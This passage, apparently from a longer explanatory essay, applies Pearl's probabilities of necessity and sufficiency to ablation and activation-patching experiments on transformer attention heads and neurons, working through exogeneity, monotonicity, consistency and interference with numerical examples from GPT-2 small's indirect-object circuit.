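# Do Counterfactual Identifiability Assumptions Hold for Neural Network Components?

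## Pearl's probabilities of causation and the assumptions behind them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A standard experiment is to switch off, or ablate, one part of a language model and see how the model's answer changes. The part is often an attention head, a small unit that carries information from one word of a text to another. Even a small model has more than a hundred heads. If the model's answer is correct with the head in place and wrong without it, the researcher will want to know whether the head was necessary for the correct answer.

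Researchers in the field use "necessary" and "sufficient" as working terms. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), for example, a head scores on necessity if removing its output hurts the model's answer to a retrieval question. It scores on sufficiency if inserting its output into a run on a control question, which does not ask for the retrieval answer, raises the probability of that answer. The study ran both tests on 50 heads and ranked them by both results together.

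Causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, has exact definitions for "necessary" and "sufficient". Wang and Li (2025), in *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models*, trace them to a 1999 paper by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl defined three "probabilities of causation": the chance that a cause was necessary for an outcome, that it was sufficient, and that it was both. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, then showed that data from a randomised experiment confine each probability to a range, and that a further assumption about how the cause works narrows the range to a single number.

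Interpretability papers rarely state assumptions of this kind. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers and found none with a section on the conditions under which its causal claims follow from its data. A second audit, by two coders, found no such section in 30 papers. Neither count measures how common the omission is, because Lin and Liu picked their ten papers by hand and the coders in the second audit saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. However common it is, an ablation that changes an answer shows only that the intervention made a difference on that run. Concluding from a set of such results that "this head was necessary" requires further assumptions, which researchers have to state and check.

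### Potential outcomes and the three probabilities

Tian and Pearl use a binary cause X and a binary outcome Y. For an attention head, x means that the head is in place and x' means that the researcher has removed it, while y is a right answer and y' is a wrong one. The potential outcome Y_x is the output the model would produce for a given prompt with the head in place, and Y_x' is the output it would produce for the same prompt without the head. So y_x means "right with the head", and y'_x' means "wrong without the head".

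A prompt has both potential outcomes whether or not anyone runs it both ways, so every prompt belongs to one of four groups. Suppose that 100 prompts divide like this:

| Group | Answer with the head | Answer without the head | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right either way | right | right | 60 |
| Right only with the head | right | wrong | 25 |
| Right only without the head | wrong | right | 10 |
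| Wrong either way | wrong | wrong | 5 |

The model would get 85 of the 100 prompts right with the head in place and 70 without it. Suppose also that the researcher tosses a coin for each prompt to decide whether to keep or remove the head. The prompts that keep the head then have the same mix of groups as all 100, apart from chance differences.

The probability of necessity, PN, concerns cases in which the cause was present and the outcome occurred:

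PN = P(y'_x' | x, y)

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the answer would have been wrong without the head, given that the head was in place and the answer was right. Of the 85 prompts the model answers correctly with the head, it would get 25 wrong without it, so PN is 25/85, or 0.29. A court needs PN when a family blames a drug for a death.

The probability of sufficiency, PS, starts from the opposite case:

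PS = P(y_x | x', y')

For prompts the model got wrong without the head, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that putting the head back would have made the answer right. The model would get 25 of these 30 prompts right with the head, so PS is about 0.83. A health official uses PS to judge how dangerous an exposure would be to healthy people who have not been exposed.

The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS, covers all prompts alike:

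PNS = P(y_x, y'_x')

The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the share of prompts on which the model answers correctly with the head and incorrectly without it. In the example, that share is 0.25.

The same head therefore has a low PN and a high PS. Most correct answers would stay correct if the head were removed, but when an answer is wrong without the head, restoring it usually corrects the answer. PS is defined with the rest of the model in place, so a high PS does not mean that the head could do the task alone. Tian and Pearl relate the three quantities by the identity PNS = P(x, y) × PN + P(x', y') × PS. With the head kept on half the prompts, P(x, y) is 0.425 and P(x', y') is 0.15. Each term is then 0.125, which gives a PNS of 0.25.

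### What two accuracy figures leave open

The table above is something a trial never delivers. A patient either takes the drug or does not, and the outcome under the other choice stays unknown. Peng Ding's textbook, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), pictures the full set of potential outcomes as a table with two columns, of which an experiment reveals one entry per row. Treating the same person twice does not get round this. Someone who skipped aspirin yesterday and kept a headache, then took aspirin today and lost one, counts as two units, "before" and "after", and each of them has one outcome missing. (A network differs from a patient here, since, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) sets out, the same input under the same intervention always gives the same output, so a researcher can run one prompt both ways.)

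Take the trial's position and suppose that the researcher runs each prompt once. The experiment then yields two accuracies, 0.85 with the head and 0.70 without it. Those two figures fit the example, but they fit other populations equally well:

| Population | Right either way | Right only with the head | Right only without the head | Wrong either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
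| A head that never does harm | 70 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| A head that often does harm | 55 | 30 | 15 | 0 |

All three rows give 85 right answers with the head and 70 without it, but PNS ranges from 0.15 to 0.30. More prompts would make the two accuracies more precise but would not narrow this range, because each accuracy covers only one condition and PNS depends on how the outcomes with and without the head combine on each prompt. A quantity is identifiable when the available data and the stated assumptions fix it to a single value. PNS, PN and PS are not identifiable from these data alone.

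### Exogeneity and monotonicity

Exogeneity means that whether the cause is present is independent of how the outcome would respond to it. Tian and Pearl write it as two equations:

P(y_x) = P(y | x) and P(y_x') = P(y | x')

The left side is the share of all prompts that would get a correct output under a given setting. The right side is the share that did get a correct output among the prompts that received that setting. The two are equal when a coin toss decides which prompts receive the setting. Confounding, in which a third factor influences both the presence of the cause and the outcome, makes them differ.

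Suppose the researcher had kept the head on the 60 prompts that are right either way and removed it on the other 40. Accuracy would then be 100% with the head and 25% without it, a gap of 0.75, although the true difference is 0.15. PN would be zero, because every prompt that kept the head would also have been answered correctly without it. But the formula that is valid under exogeneity would put PN at 0.75 or higher.

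Confounding can also hide a cause. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a painkiller. In a randomised study, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 without it. A naive calculation from these rates gives a probability of 0.125 that the drug was to blame for a user's death. Outside the study, where people chose whether to take the drug, 2 of every 1,000 users and 28 of every 1,000 non-users die. Combining the two sets of figures, Tian and Pearl find that PN is exactly 1 for people who chose the drug and died. Terminal patients had avoided the drug, so none of the users who died would have died without it. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that the numbers are contrived, but the example shows that an experiment on a whole population can mislead about the people who chose the treatment.

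Monotonicity assumes that the presence of the cause never turns a right answer into a wrong one on any prompt (in symbols, y'_x and y_x' never occur together). Epidemiologists call this "no prevention", because it means that an exposure suspected of causing a disease never protects anyone from it. Knowledge of the body may make this assumption believable for a poison. In the example, monotonicity fails because ten prompts get right answers only when the head is removed.

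An experimenter who sees only the two accuracies cannot detect those ten prompts. Tian and Pearl do give a test of monotonicity. If monotonicity holds, the overall success rate must lie between the success rate without the cause and the success rate with it. Under random assignment, however, the overall rate is an average of the other two, so the test only checks that the model does at least as well with the head as without it. The example passes, with success rates of 0.70 without the head, 0.775 overall and 0.85 with the head, because the test detects a violation only when the head harms more prompts than it helps.

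### The bounds and the point formulas

Under exogeneity alone, Tian and Pearl prove that PNS lies between two limits:

max(0, P(y|x) − P(y|x')) ≤ PNS ≤ min(P(y|x), P(y'|x'))

Every prompt that is right only with the head is both right with the head and wrong without it, so PNS cannot exceed the share of prompts in either group. The lower limit follows because the head can raise accuracy only through prompts that are right only with it. If accuracy rises by 0.15, at least 15% of prompts must be of this kind, and more if the head makes other prompts wrong. In the example, the limits are 0.15 and 0.30, the values in the second and third rows of the table of populations. Since these populations reach both limits, no other analysis of the same data can narrow the range.

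Dividing the limits for PNS by P(y|x) gives the limits for PN, and dividing them by P(y'|x') gives the limits for PS. Tian and Pearl also consider a stronger form of exogeneity, in which the pair of potential outcomes, taken jointly, is independent of the cause. Assigning the cause by coin toss guarantees this too. The stronger assumption doesn't change the limits, but it makes PN exactly PNS / P(y|x) and PS exactly PNS / P(y'|x').

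Monotonicity then removes the remaining freedom. If no prompt suffers from the head, the rise in accuracy equals the share of prompts that the head rescues, and all three quantities become identifiable:

PNS = P(y|x) − P(y|x')

PN = [P(y|x) − P(y|x')] / P(y|x)

PS = [P(y|x) − P(y|x')] / P(y'|x')

Each formula picks out the lower end of the corresponding range. Applied to the example, where monotonicity is false, they give these results:

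| Quantity | True value | Range under exogeneity | Value if one assumes monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNS | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.15 |
| PN | 0.29 | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PS | 0.83 | 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.50 |

The formula for PNS underestimates the true value by 0.10, the share of prompts that the head spoils. The rise in accuracy equals the share of prompts rescued minus the share spoiled, but the formula uses this difference as the share rescued. PS has the largest error because its denominator is only the 30 prompts that fail without the head, so miscounting ten shifts the result by a third. As long as exogeneity holds, the monotone formulas never overstate the true values, so a researcher who doubts monotonicity can still report them as lower bounds.

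These expressions were in use long before anyone derived them as probabilities of causation. Epidemiologists call the first the risk difference and the second the excess risk ratio, which equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk P(y|x) / P(y|x'). Courts have often held a defendant responsible when the relative risk exceeds 2. Tian and Pearl show that, without confounding, a relative risk above 2 guarantees a PN above one half, so the practice is cautious. They also complain that the literature on attribution rarely makes exogeneity and monotonicity explicit. Lin and Liu found much the same in interpretability 25 years later.

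Later work considers other kinds of outcomes and different assumptions. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) surveys several versions of monotonicity, including one for outcomes with several ordered levels that yields only bounds on PN. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) drops the assumption that a unit and its treatment determine the outcome, and replaces monotonicity with the weaker condition that, for each unit, the outcome is at least as probable with the cause as without it. The classical formula then no longer identifies PNS, whose true value can exceed the formula's value by up to a quarter of the distance between that value and 1.

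### No interference and consistency

Tian and Pearl state exogeneity and monotonicity explicitly in their theorems. Using the symbol Y_x already assumes two further conditions. Ding's textbook describes them as hidden assumptions of the notation and credits the statistician Donald Rubin with making them explicit in 1980 as the "stable unit treatment value assumption".

The first condition is no interference, which means that a unit's outcome depends on its own treatment and not on the treatments other units receive (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025, *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*). Vaccination is the usual counterexample, since my chance of catching flu falls when my friends get their shots. Without this condition, each person in a study of N people has 2^N potential outcomes instead of two, for a treatment that is either given or withheld. The matching condition for a network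 component is that its effect does not depend on the state of the other components. A model with 144 heads has 2^144 combinations of kept and removed heads, but the single subscript in Y_x gives the state of only one head.

The second condition, consistency, requires a well-defined treatment. Ding's example of an ill-defined treatment is a lower body mass index, which a person can reach by diet, exercise or surgery, with different effects on health. For a component, consistency means that different ways of removing it give the same outcome. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) notes that some statisticians prefer to call this requirement "treatment-variation irrelevance" and keep "consistency" for the rule that the observed outcome equals the potential outcome under the treatment received.

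Researchers dispute whether that rule is an assumption. *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2010) argues that it is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals and holds even when versions of a treatment have different side effects, which Pearl thinks should be recorded in the causal model. Tian and Pearl accordingly use the rule in their derivations as a property of counterfactuals, without listing it among the premises of their theorems. The two positions differ little in practice, because an experimenter still has to specify which removal x' refers to, either by assuming that all removals give the same outcome or by making the distinction part of the model.

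If either condition fails, PN has no single true value, whereas a failure of monotonicity leaves PN with a true value that the formula does not give. When two ways of removing a head give different answers, Y_x' does not refer to any one outcome, and each way has its own PN. If the first method left the model with an accuracy of 0.70 and the second with 0.80, the correct range for PNS would be 0.15 to 0.30 under the first and 0.05 to 0.20 under the second.

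### The parts of a transformer and the means of removing them

The networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The sentence suits causal experiments because it has one right answer and one obvious wrong one, and because researchers can swap the names without changing the grammar.

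A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each, called the residual stream. The list starts as a description of the token and its position, and every layer adds to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the stream after any layer as the starting values plus everything the attention heads and MLP blocks have added so far. Later layers take their input from this sum, so their output depends on what earlier layers added.

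An attention head moves information between tokens. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, uses them to mix information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. At the end of the IOI sentence, a head that puts most of its weight on "Mary" can bring that name to the position where the model predicts the next word. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. An MLP neuron is one of the numbers between the two multiplications. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses "component" mainly for neurons and attention heads, and the word can also refer to a set of them.

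At the last position, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because other continuations, such as "the", also receive some probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the logit difference because it cancels out anything that raises both names' scores equally. They warn that it also improves when an intervention only lowers the wrong answer's score.

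Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can estimate a head's direct contribution, which is how far its own output pushes the logits towards "Mary". The head's total effect is the change in the model's output when the head is removed and every later component is recomputed without it. Removing a head and rerunning the model measures the total effect, which can differ widely from the direct contribution.

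To remove a component, researchers overwrite its activation, the value it produces on a given run. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, and they point out that zero is arbitrary because later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual average. They instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average over a reference set of prompts. They built that set from sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, so that the average shows that a name belongs in a certain place but not which name it is. Resample ablation substitutes the component's value from one other prompt.

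Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe step by step. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt while overwriting one activation with its saved value, and measures how far the output moves towards the answer for the first prompt. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Patching between "John and Mary … John" and "John and Mary … Mary" finds components that track which person is giving the drink, but misses components that only register that a name should come next.

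Noising patches a value from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one, and denoising patches a value from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda say that noising shows which activations are "necessary to maintain" the behaviour and denoising shows which are "sufficient to restore" it. Noising resembles Pearl's PN because it begins with a right answer, and denoising resembles PS because it begins with a wrong one. But the two experiments begin from different prompts, and the identity that connects PN, PS and PNS holds only within a single population. Researchers also tend to report the average change in a score, whereas PN and PS are shares of cases.

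Components that carry out a behaviour together form a circuit. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph, where the nodes are components and the edges are the flow of information between them. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for the IOI task. To test whether these heads were sufficient as a group, they knocked out everything outside the circuit and checked whether the model could still perform the task.

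Applying Pearl's definitions to such results requires a yes-or-no outcome. The simplest choice is to call an answer right when the logit difference is above zero, but this can hide large effects. If removing a head lowers the logit difference on one prompt from 3.5 to 0.5, the answer stays right, so the head counts as unnecessary for that prompt even though it supplied most of the margin. Heimersheim and Nanda raise the same problem for accuracy and other all-or-nothing measures: many components contribute to an answer, and a real contributor can look irrelevant because removing it does not move the result past the threshold. They recommend continuous measures for finding the components that matter, and accept accuracy for confirming a circuit already proposed.

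## What the assumptions mean for an attention head or a neuron

Pearl's definitions apply to any cause and outcome that each take two values. For a component of a language model, the units are prompts, the treatment is the state of the component, and the outcome is the model's answer.

| Term | Drug trial | Ablation experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A patient | A prompt |
| Cause present (x) | The patient takes the drug | The component keeps the value it computes |
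| Cause absent (x') | The patient goes without | The researcher overwrites that value |
| Outcome | Recovery or no recovery | A right or a wrong answer |
| Background conditions | The patient's body and history, mostly unrecorded | The prompt, plus any random numbers that help to choose the answer |

The probabilities of causation are then proportions of prompts, so PN has a value only for a stated set of prompts. How necessary a head is can change with that set. For example, a head that many IOI answers depend on may make no difference on arithmetic prompts.

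A neuron's activation can take many values, so the researcher has to name two to compare, such as the neuron's own value and zero. *Seeking the Necessary and Sufficient Causal Features in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines PNS this way, for a pair of values of a learned feature. To describe the treatment fully, the researcher also has to specify where it applies and for how long. An attention head acts at every token of the prompt, and a researcher can overwrite its output at only the last token or at all of them. If the answer is several tokens long, the researcher also has to decide whether to overwrite the head's output again for each new token.

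### Running the same prompt twice

A researcher can run the same prompt with and without an attention head and see both outcomes, which a trial can never show for one patient. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, explain why this is enough to determine the counterfactual. In a functional causal model, an equation determines each variable from other variables, and a "context" sets everything that comes from outside the model. If the equations contain no loops, a context fixes the value of every variable, both as the model stands and after any intervention.

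A network with frozen weights fits this description, with its layers as the equations and the prompt as the context. If the model always outputs its highest-scoring token, its output is deterministic, and the two runs show both potential outcomes.

The researcher can therefore fill in the earlier example's hypothetical table with observed results, and PNS is the share of prompts that the model gets right only with the head. This calculation does not require monotonicity, because the researcher can observe the ten prompts that the model gets wrong only with the head. It does not require exogeneity either, because every prompt receives both settings, so the assignment of prompts to settings cannot be biased.

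Counting also gives PN, which is the share of the model's right answers that turn wrong when the researcher removes the head. In ordinary use the head is never absent, so the second term of Tian and Pearl's identity is zero and PNS equals accuracy multiplied by PN.

PS is less straightforward. It concerns cases in which the head is absent and the answer is wrong, and no ordinary run is of that kind. The probability of such a case is zero, so PS has no value until an experimenter creates some. Its value then depends on which prompts the experimenter chooses:

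- If the experimenter removes the head on all 100 prompts, 30 answers are wrong and restoring the head corrects 25 of them, so PS is 0.83.
- If the experimenter removes it only on the 15 prompts that the model gets wrong with the head in place, five answers are still wrong and restoring the head corrects none, so PS is 0.

The network is the same in both cases, so a researcher who reports a PS needs to state where they removed the head, even if they ran every prompt with and without it.

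These counts are exact for the prompts tested, but using them to estimate PNS for other prompts from the same source introduces sampling error. If the model answered 250 of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts correctly only with the head, a 95% interval for PNS would run from about 0.22 to 0.28. Prompts from a different source may give a different PNS.

The argument also depends on the computation being repeatable. Rounding can vary with the hardware and with how software batches prompts, so it is worth checking that an unmodified run gives the same answer when repeated. The argument applies only to one specified way of removing the head, with the rest of the network unmodified.

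### Answers drawn at random

Language models often draw a token at random according to the probabilities instead of giving the highest-scoring one, which brings back some of the uncertainty present in a trial. Suppose that on one prompt the right answer has a probability of 0.6 with the head and 0.5 without it. How often would a draw be right with the head and wrong without it?

The limits from the previous section apply, with draws in place of prompts. PNS is at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.10 and at most 0.5, the probability of a wrong answer without the head. Repeating the runs thousands of times would confirm the 0.6 and the 0.5 but would not show how to pair the draws under one setting with those under the other.

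Galhotra and Halpern get a single value for PNS, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, by assuming that the outcomes under the two settings are independent. They think the assumption is reasonable when a researcher can observe everything that directly influences the outcome, but warn that it can fail when a hidden factor affects the outcome under both settings. In one of their examples, dropping independence raises the probability of a counterfactual event from a quarter to a half without changing any entry in the model's probability tables.

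For a language model, the hidden factor would be the random numbers used to sample the answer. Drawing new numbers for each run makes the outcomes with and without the head independent. But someone who asks what *this* answer would have been without the head usually means to keep the randomness the same, and there is more than one way to do that.

One way is the Gumbel-max model, which adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its original probability. To find the counterfactual answer, the researcher keeps the random numbers, substitutes the probabilities from the run without the head, and picks the highest total again.

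The Gumbel-max model has a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose the draw with the head produced "Mary", and removing the head multiplies the probability of "Mary" by at least as much as it multiplies the probability of "John". Then the counterfactual answer cannot be "John", because "Mary" already had the higher total and the change adds at least as much to it as to the total for "John". When there are only two possible answers, this rules out harm from a head that raises the probability of the right one, so PNS takes its monotone value, 0.10.

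With three or more tokens, the monotone value no longer follows. Suppose the probabilities on one prompt are as follows, treating very small ones as zero:

| Token | With the head | Without the head |
|---|---|---|
| Mary (right) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| John | 0.4 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the Gumbel-max model, the chance that "Mary" is sampled both times is 1 / (1 + S). Each wrong token has two ratios, its probability divided by that of "Mary" under each setting, and S is the sum of the larger ratio for each token. Here the larger ratios are 0.4/0.6 for "John" and 0.5/0.5 for "the", so S is 1.67 and the chance is 0.375. PNS is 0.6 − 0.375, or about 0.23. On another 12.5% of draws, the head turns a right answer into a wrong one.

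Many programs sample in a different way. They lay the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, and choose the token on which a single random number falls. Reusing that number for both runs seems just as natural as reusing Gumbel noise, but the result now depends on the order of the tokens:

| How the two draws are linked | PNS |
|---|---|
| One number, tokens in the order Mary, John, the | 0.10 |
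| Shared Gumbel noise | 0.23 |
| Independent draws | 0.30 |
| One number, tokens in the order John, Mary, the | 0.50 |

In every row the model is right 60% of the time with the head and 50% without it, so a researcher could not determine from separate draws which row is correct. If the program samples by one of these methods, the researcher can save its random numbers and reuse them. But the resulting PNS partly reflects how the program samples, so reordering the vocabulary would change the PNS without changing any weights.

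A researcher can avoid the problem by treating the probability as the outcome. The network computes it deterministically, so two runs, one with the head and one without, are enough to show that removing the head on this prompt lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.6 to 0.5. This result is specific to the prompt, the head and the method of removal, and it does not establish whether the head was necessary for a particular draw.

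### Whether a rerun counts as a counterfactual

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, are more doubtful about what such experiments can establish. They use Pearl's "causal ladder", which separates questions about association (whether two things go together), intervention (what happens when someone changes one of them) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case). They place ablation and activation patching at the intervention level, and they write that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

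Pearl's method for counterfactuals has three steps. Abduction infers the background conditions from the observed case, action changes the chosen variable, and prediction works out the consequences with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues hold that patching performs only the action step, because the researcher has no structural causal model for the other two. Their example is a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They argue that the researcher must infer what else in the model's internal state determined "Paris" before saying what the model would have answered if layer 5 had held its values from "The Colosseum is in".

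In a frozen network that picks its highest-scoring token, there is nothing to infer beyond the prompt. The paper's notation defines each layer as a function of the layer before it. So if a researcher overwrites all of layer 5 with its values from the Colosseum prompt, every later layer computes what it computed on that prompt, and the network gives the same answer. If the researcher overwrites only one head, the original prompt still determines everything that the head does not affect. The network's code therefore serves as the structural model. Abduction means keeping the prompt, and prediction means running the remaining layers.

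One passage in the paper comes close to accepting this. It discusses a prompt that has tricked a model into giving a harmful answer, and asks which change to the activations would have made the model refuse. It states that such a counterfactual result supports the claim that the change would have caused refusal on that run, and that a structural model is needed only to extend the claim to other inputs. Elsewhere, however, the main text and an appendix both require a structural model even for a claim about a single input. The main text explains that such a model must specify what stays fixed, which in a rerun is the prompt and the weights. The paper's open questions include when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

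The objection is stronger against two other kinds of claim. The first concerns human concepts such as honesty or location. The code defines how layer 5 depends on layer 4, but not which pattern of activations represents "location", so a rerun alone cannot show what would have happened if the model had represented a different location. The second is based on averages. Joshi and colleagues express what patching establishes as a difference between two averages over prompts. Running every prompt twice gives a pair of results for each prompt, but a reader who sees only the averages does not have those pairs.

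They also tried to measure how often papers claim more than their methods support. About half of 186 claims from 50 papers could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Typical examples were "encodes" and "*the* circuit" in reports of patching results. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified the claims, and 43 of them were checked against the original papers. They call the mismatches potential because a word like "encodes" may just be a habit of the field. Their scheme also rates patching as interventional evidence, so it would presumably rate a claim about a single prompt as too strong even when the researchers had rerun that prompt.

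Lin and Liu instead demand that authors state their assumptions, and they name three for activation patching. Circuit completeness means that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways. Pathway exclusivity means that patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. Metric sufficiency means that the score reflects the behaviour of interest. A researcher who counts changed answers needs both of the first two assumptions to claim that the model *normally* produces the answer through this circuit, but needs neither to claim only that the answers changed.

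Their ten-paper audit also checked for discussion of assumptions outside dedicated sections. Six of the papers discussed their assumptions in part. Three included some analysis of what would happen if an assumption failed, and none included a test that, by the audit's criteria, could have refuted the causal claim. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness, which measures how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, in place of an argument about assumptions. Only one person coded these papers.

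The 30-paper audit is less informative. It found no paper with a section on assumptions, but that result was almost guaranteed because its coders read abstracts, where such a section could hardly appear. The two coders also agreed only weakly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The audit counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an argument, depending on the rule for settling disagreements. Under the stricter rule, two of the seven papers on activation patching did this. Lin and Liu attribute this lower rate to earlier work on the ways patching can mislead.

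### Where the assumptions return

The two-run count supports only a claim about particular prompts, one way of removing the component, and one state of the network. Broader claims again depend on the four assumptions.

#### Monotonicity

When a paper reports that removing a head lowers accuracy from 85% to 70%, a reader who concludes that the head was necessary on 15% of prompts has assumed monotonicity. A reader can make the same mistake with the average logit difference. An average fall of 1 could mean a fall of 1 on every prompt, or a fall of 3 on half of them and a rise of 1 on the other half. The experiment already produces the number of prompts in each of the four groups, so publishing those counts would settle the question for accuracy without further experiments.

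Some machine-learning studies have both settings available and still use the formulas that assume monotonicity. González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, use PN and PS to test whether language models reason correctly about arithmetic. The cause here is a fact in the problem rather than a part of the network. Their formulas combine ordinary frequencies with the results of an intervention, and hold only under monotonicity:

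PN = [P(y) − P(y | do(x'))] / P(x, y)

PS = [P(y | do(x)) − P(y)] / P(x', y')

Here do(x) means setting the cause to x. One of their problems is about how divisibility by 3 affects divisibility by 6 for the numbers from 1 to 400. Monotonicity holds because making a number divisible by 3 never stops it from being divisible by 6. The true PN is 1 and the true PS is 0.50. The answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, gave 0.984 and 0.505.

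Another of their problems is to work out, for three whole numbers between 1 and 8, how the first number being even affects whether the sum is even. Monotonicity fails because making the first number even makes the sum even when the other two add up to an even number, but odd when they add up to an odd number. The sum is even half the time whatever the first number is, so both formulas give zero. Yet the true PN and PS are both 1, because switching the first number between odd and even always switches the sum too. Listing the 512 possible triples and making that switch in each would show this.

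Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surface Structure*, assume monotonicity because, they explain, PN and PS cannot be estimated from observational data without it. They edited questions that a model had answered correctly. One kind of edit changed both the meaning and the wording, and the other changed only the wording. Their score is the share of answers that changed after the first kind of edit minus the share that changed after the second. They prove that, under monotonicity, the score is a weighted sum of PS and PN.

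PS, PN and the two weights cannot be negative, so under monotonicity the true score cannot fall below zero. Han and colleagues report a negative score for Meta's open model Llama-3-8b on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They suggest that the model lacked the relevant knowledge or had not activated it, and found that further training on the task raised the score. Unless the negative score came from sampling error, it also means that monotonicity was false for that model and task. Han and colleagues made both kinds of edit to the same questions, so they could have checked the assumption on each one. Any question whose answer changed after the rewording but not after the change of meaning violates it.

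Chen and colleagues try to make monotonicity hold by adding a penalty, meant to make violations less likely, when they train a network to find features with a high PNS. They want the probability of a wrong outcome with the feature, multiplied by the probability of a right outcome without it, to be zero. A product of exactly zero would guarantee monotonicity, but a small one still allows violations. If both probabilities were 0.1, the product would be only 0.01, yet up to 10% of cases could be violations. The two probabilities are again averages, so only the paired outcomes would show how many violations there are.

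#### Exogeneity

Exogeneity matters whenever a researcher compares natural activations instead of setting them. The prompt determines both how strongly a neuron fires and what answer the model gives, so the two can be correlated even when neither affects the other.

Suppose 100 prompts are easy and 100 are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. A neuron fires strongly on 90 of the easy prompts and 10 of the hard ones but has no effect on the answer. When it fires strongly, the model gets 84 out of 100 answers right (81 easy and 3 hard). When it doesn't, the model gets 36 out of 100 right. The formula for PNS under exogeneity and monotonicity would give 0.48, although the true value is zero.

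Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem for refusal. Activations in some layer may accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request, but a different concept in an earlier layer may affect both those activations and the refusal. Ablation removes this kind of confounding because the researcher, not the prompt, determines whether the component keeps its value.

#### Consistency

The two-run count gives a PNS for one way of removing the component. With three ways, a researcher can run each prompt four times and get three values of PNS. Consistency requires the three ways to agree on every prompt, and comparing accuracies cannot establish this. For example, a model might get 30 of 100 prompts wrong under zero ablation and 30 wrong under mean ablation, and these could be the same prompts or entirely different ones.

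In resample ablation, each donor prompt supplies a different replacement value, so whether the model is wrong without the head can depend on the donor as well as the prompt. The researcher can name one donor or report the share of donors that change the answer. This randomness is less of a problem than random sampling of the answer, because the answer with the head in place is certain. When one of the two outcomes is certain, the upper and lower limits on PNS are equal. For a prompt that the model gets right with the head, PNS is the share of donors that make the answer wrong.

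An experiment on neurons in a true-or-false task, described below, gives some evidence about how much the replacement value matters in practice.

#### No interference

The no-interference assumption, in its original sense, is easily met here. The units are prompts, and removing a head on one prompt cannot change the answer to another, because a frozen network that processes each prompt separately carries nothing over between them.

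The difficulty is that the symbol Y_x' does not specify the state of the other components. In the two-run count, they start in their usual state, and those in later layers respond to the removal. The resulting PNS applies to that state and may not hold after a researcher removes a second head, retrains the model or cuts it down to a small circuit, or when the researcher copies the head's output into a run on another prompt. Later sections cover measurements of such interactions and a head in one of Alibaba's Qwen models whose output does not carry over to another prompt.

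In an extreme case, the values can be as far apart as 0 and 1. Suppose that a model answers every prompt correctly as long as at least one of two heads is in place, and always fails when both are removed. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so each has a PNS of 0. Once the researcher has removed one of them, the other has a PNS of 1. Both counts are correct, and neither relies on monotonicity or exogeneity. But the zero measured in the intact network does not show that the head does nothing.

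## Backup heads in GPT-2 small and the problem of redundant causes

GPT-2 small comes close to the model just described, which needs only one of two heads. Three of its heads copy the right name to the end of an IOI sentence. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the model still favoured the right name by almost as much as before, because other heads replaced most of their contribution.

### How the circuit picks the name

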